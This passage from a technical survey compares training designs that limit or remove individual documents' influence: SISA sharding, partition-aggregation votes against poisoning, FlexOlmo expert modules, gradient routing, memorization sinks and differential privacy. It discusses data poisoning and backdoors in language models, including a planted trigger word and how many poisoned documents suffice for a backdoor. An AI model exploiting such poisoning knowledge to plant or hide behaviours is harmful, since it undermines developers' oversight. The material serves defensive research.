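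Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response and tested whether the scores could identify the responses that contained "QZXBT". At this point, the model used the word in 82% to 93% of its responses, so a response without it was improbable. Ranking responses by probability alone worked at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for probability, comparing gradient directions gave AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs, where 0.5 is chance. With a new set of responses from the second model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An auditor who ran the analysis once could therefore have concluded either that the method worked or that it did no better than chance.

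The gradient of the word "QZXBT" alone pointed consistently in the direction of the behavior in all three runs, but only when Nautiyal computed that direction from real responses containing the word. The signal disappeared in the gradient of the whole response, where one word has very little effect. Scoring individual words may therefore work better, as it did for hidden animal preferences in number sequences. It is less clear how this would help with deception or sycophancy, which may not depend on any particular word.

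These results come from a small model and an artificial behavior, so they don't rule out attribution in reinforcement learning. They do give an auditor some easy checks. An attribution score should predict the behavior better than gradient size or the response's probability does, and the result should hold across several training runs and sets of responses. The developer also needs to save the responses during training. Nautiyal's logs kept only a coded fingerprint of each one, so the tests of individual responses had to use new text from the same model.

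## Training methods that keep documents' effects separate

A developer can make a document's influence easier to trace and remove by deciding, before training, which documents may change which parameters. Alternatively, the developer can let every document change all the parameters but limit how much any one document can affect the result. Both approaches make the model worse or more expensive, and neither helps with a model that is already trained.

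### Splitting the data among separate models

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced a design called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It has four parts:

1. Divide the training data into shards, so that each document is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between models.
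3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, saving the parameters before each new slice.
4. Answer a question by giving it to every model and taking a majority vote or an average.

To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on its shard, starting from the parameters saved just before training on its slice. The other models never trained on the document, so this is exact unlearning.

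Suppose we put the numbers 2 and 4 in one shard and 6 and 8 in another, and train a model on each shard to predict the mean of its numbers. The two models predict 3 and 7, which average 5. If we remove the 8 and retrain the second model, it predicts 6 and the average falls to 4.5. This is exactly what the sharded design would have produced without the 8, although a single model trained on 2, 4 and 6 would predict 4. Measuring a leave-one-out effect in such a system would also require retraining only one small model.

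With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing one document can be 510 times faster than full retraining, but only if the document is in the last slice. For a document in a random slice, slicing saves only about a third of the work on its shard. Removing several documents also tends to require retraining several shards. For example, 18 random documents would fall in about 12 of the 20. The measured savings were therefore much smaller than 510-fold.

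| Dataset | Documents removed | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model trained on a twentieth of the data sees few examples of each. Starting from networks already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 percentage points. But all the models then share whatever the networks learned from those images, and retraining one shard's model can't remove it.

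### A vote that a few documents can't change

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use the same kind of separation to defend image classifiers against poisoning. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k groups based only on its content, so adding an example can't move any other example to a different group. They train one classifier on each group and use the classifiers' most common answer as the final prediction.

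Adding or removing one training example affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against any

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. If 50 models vote 35 to 15, the formula gives at least 9. Nine poisoned documents could change the vote to 26 to 24 at most, while a tenth could produce a tie. Editing an existing document counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another that may belong to a different group.

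This guarantee doesn't require anyone to recognize the poison or estimate its influence. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without poison.

The table shows how much the guarantee reduced performance on two sets of images. The third column gives the number of changes to the training data at which half the test images still had a correct, guaranteed answer.

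| Images | Models | Changes tolerated for half the test images | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |

On CIFAR-10, using more models weakened the guarantee, because models trained on so few images disagreed too often to produce large majorities. The guarantee can cover at most half as many changes as there are models. To cover 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to give language models a working backdoor, a developer would need at least 500 models in almost complete agreement.

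The vote probably stops many attacks that the proof doesn't cover, because the proof assumes that one poisoned document is enough to change a model's answer. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over 50 models, each model would train on only five.

### Why neither design suits one large language model

A language model needs a large and varied corpus to learn to write well, and both designs give each model only a fraction of it. Answering a prompt with 50 models would also mean running all 50, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among 50 different free-form replies. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, conclude that designs like SISA are rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage.

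Removal would remain expensive too. If a developer divided a $2.75 million training run like Olmo 3's into 20 shards, retraining one shard's model from the start would cost roughly $140,000. Removing 250 similar documents scattered at random would probably affect every shard, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

### Modules that a developer can leave out

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, keep one shared language model and put the data they may later want to exclude into separate modules. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then made seven copies of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and trained each copy on 50 billion tokens from a different source:

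- news
- creative writing
- code
- academic papers
- educational text
- mathematics
- Reddit posts

The rest of the model stayed fixed, so each source could change only its own module, called an expert, and a short list of numbers used for routing. The combined model has 37 billion parameters. Its router compares the experts' lists with the text and sends each token to the four most suitable experts, including the public one.

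Deleting an expert and its routing numbers removes that source without retraining. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but barely changed on unrelated tasks. The other experts had never trained on the news data, so the result is the model they would have built without it. The one small exception is in the best version, where they also tuned the router on public text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to each private source. That tuning could preserve a faint trace of a source after its expert is gone.

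An expert that stays in the model can still reveal its training data. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations of each. The mathematics expert on its own produced near copies of 1.6% of the documents, and the combined model did so for 0.7%. The public model, which had never trained on the mathematics data, did so for 0.1%, presumably because some continuations are predictable.

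A smaller version of FlexOlmo, with three private sources, averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. A similar model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5, but took about twice as much computation to train. With equal computation and half the data, that model averaged 46.3. Keeping the sources separate therefore added little to the computation needed for training, but the full FlexOlmo uses 20 billion parameters for each token it processes, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

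If each of a model's experts was trained on a different source, an auditor could turn the experts off one at a time to test which source is responsible for a misaligned behavior. This would directly measure the combined effect of each source's documents, without retraining or influence scores. It wouldn't identify individual documents within a source, and it could miss a behavior that the model learned from two sources.

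### Steering what a model learns into chosen parameters

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes a way to separate documents' effects within a single network. The whole network processes every text, but developers control which parameters each text can change. For example, they can block most of the gradient from stories about forests so that those stories update only a few extra neurons. Deleting those neurons after training should remove what the model learned from the stories.

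The team first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The model was meant to forget the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data was the most robust method. When some were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering did, but performance on the other stories got worse as the team routed more data.

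Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the labeled stories have trained the extra neurons to predict text about forests, those neurons also help predict unlabeled forest stories. The network then makes smaller errors on the unlabeled stories, so the rest of it has less to learn from them.

The method showed promise but also had a drawback in a test on a model with 700 million parameters. Researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. They repaired the damage with a little training on general text, then tried to restore the knowledge by training on two passages about hazardous biology. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with the model before the deletion.

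| Test text | Immediately after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, ignoring the 20 words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General educational web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

At first, the deletion worsened the model's predictions of general text even more than its predictions of biology text. After the repair, the model gave each word of the biology text about 17% less probability than before the deletion, and each word of general text about 3% less. The lasting effect was therefore larger on biology, but the model was far from losing all its knowledge of the subject.

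Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of training data differently:

- Text labeled for removal updates only the parameters set aside for it.
- Text labeled as safe passes through the network with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled text trains the whole network normally.

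Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the parameters meant to hold the Spanish. To measure leakage, they left some Spanish stories unlabeled and asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In one test, 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens taught the remaining parameters the same amount of Spanish that an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. For this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because an ordinary model learns from every document the filter misses.

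Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, so the trend may not continue in models thousands of times that size.

The team also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient on other subjects. Restoring the model's performance on biology took 92 million tokens of further biology training, the same number as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. The knowledge of biology therefore seems to have been mostly absent from the remaining parameters rather than hidden in them. But these tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

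### Separating memorized text from general skills

Ordinary gradient masking works badly when the model also learns useful skills from the data to be removed. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used it to confine learning from repeated stories to separate neurons. The rest of the network learned more slowly because it couldn't learn from those stories. It also came to rely on the separate neurons, so deleting them made the model worse.

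Their alternative gives each document an identification number that determines which "sink" neurons, from a larger pool, are active when the model trains on it. All documents also update the shared neurons. Repeating a document strengthens the same sink neurons each time, while training on other documents tends to erase its particular wording from the shared neurons. General skills remain in the shared neurons because many documents reinforce them. After training, the developer deletes all the sink neurons.

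The team trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text and repeated children's stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones, without making the models worse at new stories. In smaller tests, the method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identification number, but not when half did. Near-copies of a document could also make the method fail unless the developer gave them all the same number.

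Memorization sinks come closest to separating individual documents, and they don't require knowing which documents are harmful. But there are far fewer sink neurons than documents, so documents share them, and the experiments deleted all the sinks rather than those of one document. What the model learns from many documents in common also stays in the shared neurons outside the sinks, and this would probably include a misaligned behavior learned from thousands of examples.

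### The need for labels

Expert modules, gradient routing and selective gradient masking separate groups of documents that the developer has already labeled. Labels can be wrong even for a well-defined subject. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Absorption can still work when some labels are missing, as long as the labeled examples teach the model something that also helps it predict the unlabeled ones.

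Labels can also record a document's source instead of its subject. Labeling by source would have separated even the number sequences that pass on a hidden preference. A developer could give each source its own module without knowing which source is harmful, but the number of modules limits how finely the developer can divide the data.

### A mathematical limit on one document's influence

Differential privacy needs no labels, because it limits the influence of every record in the training data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a randomized training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

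Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. For example, S could be all the models that give misaligned replies more than 5% of the time. If training without a certain document produces such a model 1% of the time, and ε is 2, then adding the document can raise that chance to at most about 7.4% (because e^2 is about 7.4), plus δ. The same limit on the increase applies to the chance of one harmful reply, averaged over training runs, because using the model can't weaken the guarantee.

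At each training step, the usual method calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. Shortening limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the record was included.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of documents. Adding k documents means applying the inequality k times, so the factor becomes e^(kε). With an ε of 2, the factor is about 403 for three documents and 2,981 for four. If an outcome would otherwise occur once in 1,000 training runs, the limit on its probability with four documents is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. For 250 documents, the factor is e^500, or about 10^217. To keep the factor for the whole group at 7.4, the developer would need an ε of 0.008 per document, which would require far more noise.

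An empty guarantee doesn't rule out that 250 documents could change the model, but the noise and the shortened gradients might still stop them.

Differential privacy also doesn't remove a record's influence. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a record counts as forgotten only if its influence is zero. That requires an ε of zero, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data.

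### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step combined the gradients of about 518,000 sequences, because a large batch makes the noise added for privacy small compared with what the gradients have in common.

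The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not documents. Google joined short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately. For a short document that appears in only one sequence, the factor is 7.4. If it appears in seven sequences, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million. A document that fills ten sequences has a factor of about 485 million even if it appears only once. Near-copies on other websites would weaken the protection in the same way.

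Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens from each and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original text. They found no exact or approximate memorization, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. The loss of quality was large, as the table shows.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
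| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

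The especially large gap on factual questions is expected, because learning a fact that appears in only a few documents depends on their individual influence. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by fine-tuning GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI products that it couldn't have seen in pretraining. They then had it write articles on those subjects and checked each claim against the real article.

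Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private training, the share was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, which was no better than before fine-tuning. The private models filled the gaps in what they had learned with false statements. In a separate experiment, a private model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the training data. Under stricter privacy limits, the model didn't learn even the facts that were repeated most often.

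Harmful behaviors should follow the same pattern. A strict limit would probably stop a model from learning a behavior from a single document, but not from hundreds, unless it also stopped the model from learning ordinary facts repeated as often.

### Choosing a design before training

A developer can therefore accept trade-offs to be able to remove known groups of documents, or to limit the influence of each single document. Shi and colleagues suggest combining the two by training an expert module with differential privacy when its data is sensitive. The developer could then remove the whole source later, and until then no single record in it could have much effect. The combination would still not protect against a few hundred harmful documents scattered across trusted sources, because they are too many for the privacy guarantee to usefully limit their combined effect and they have no module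 of their own to remove.
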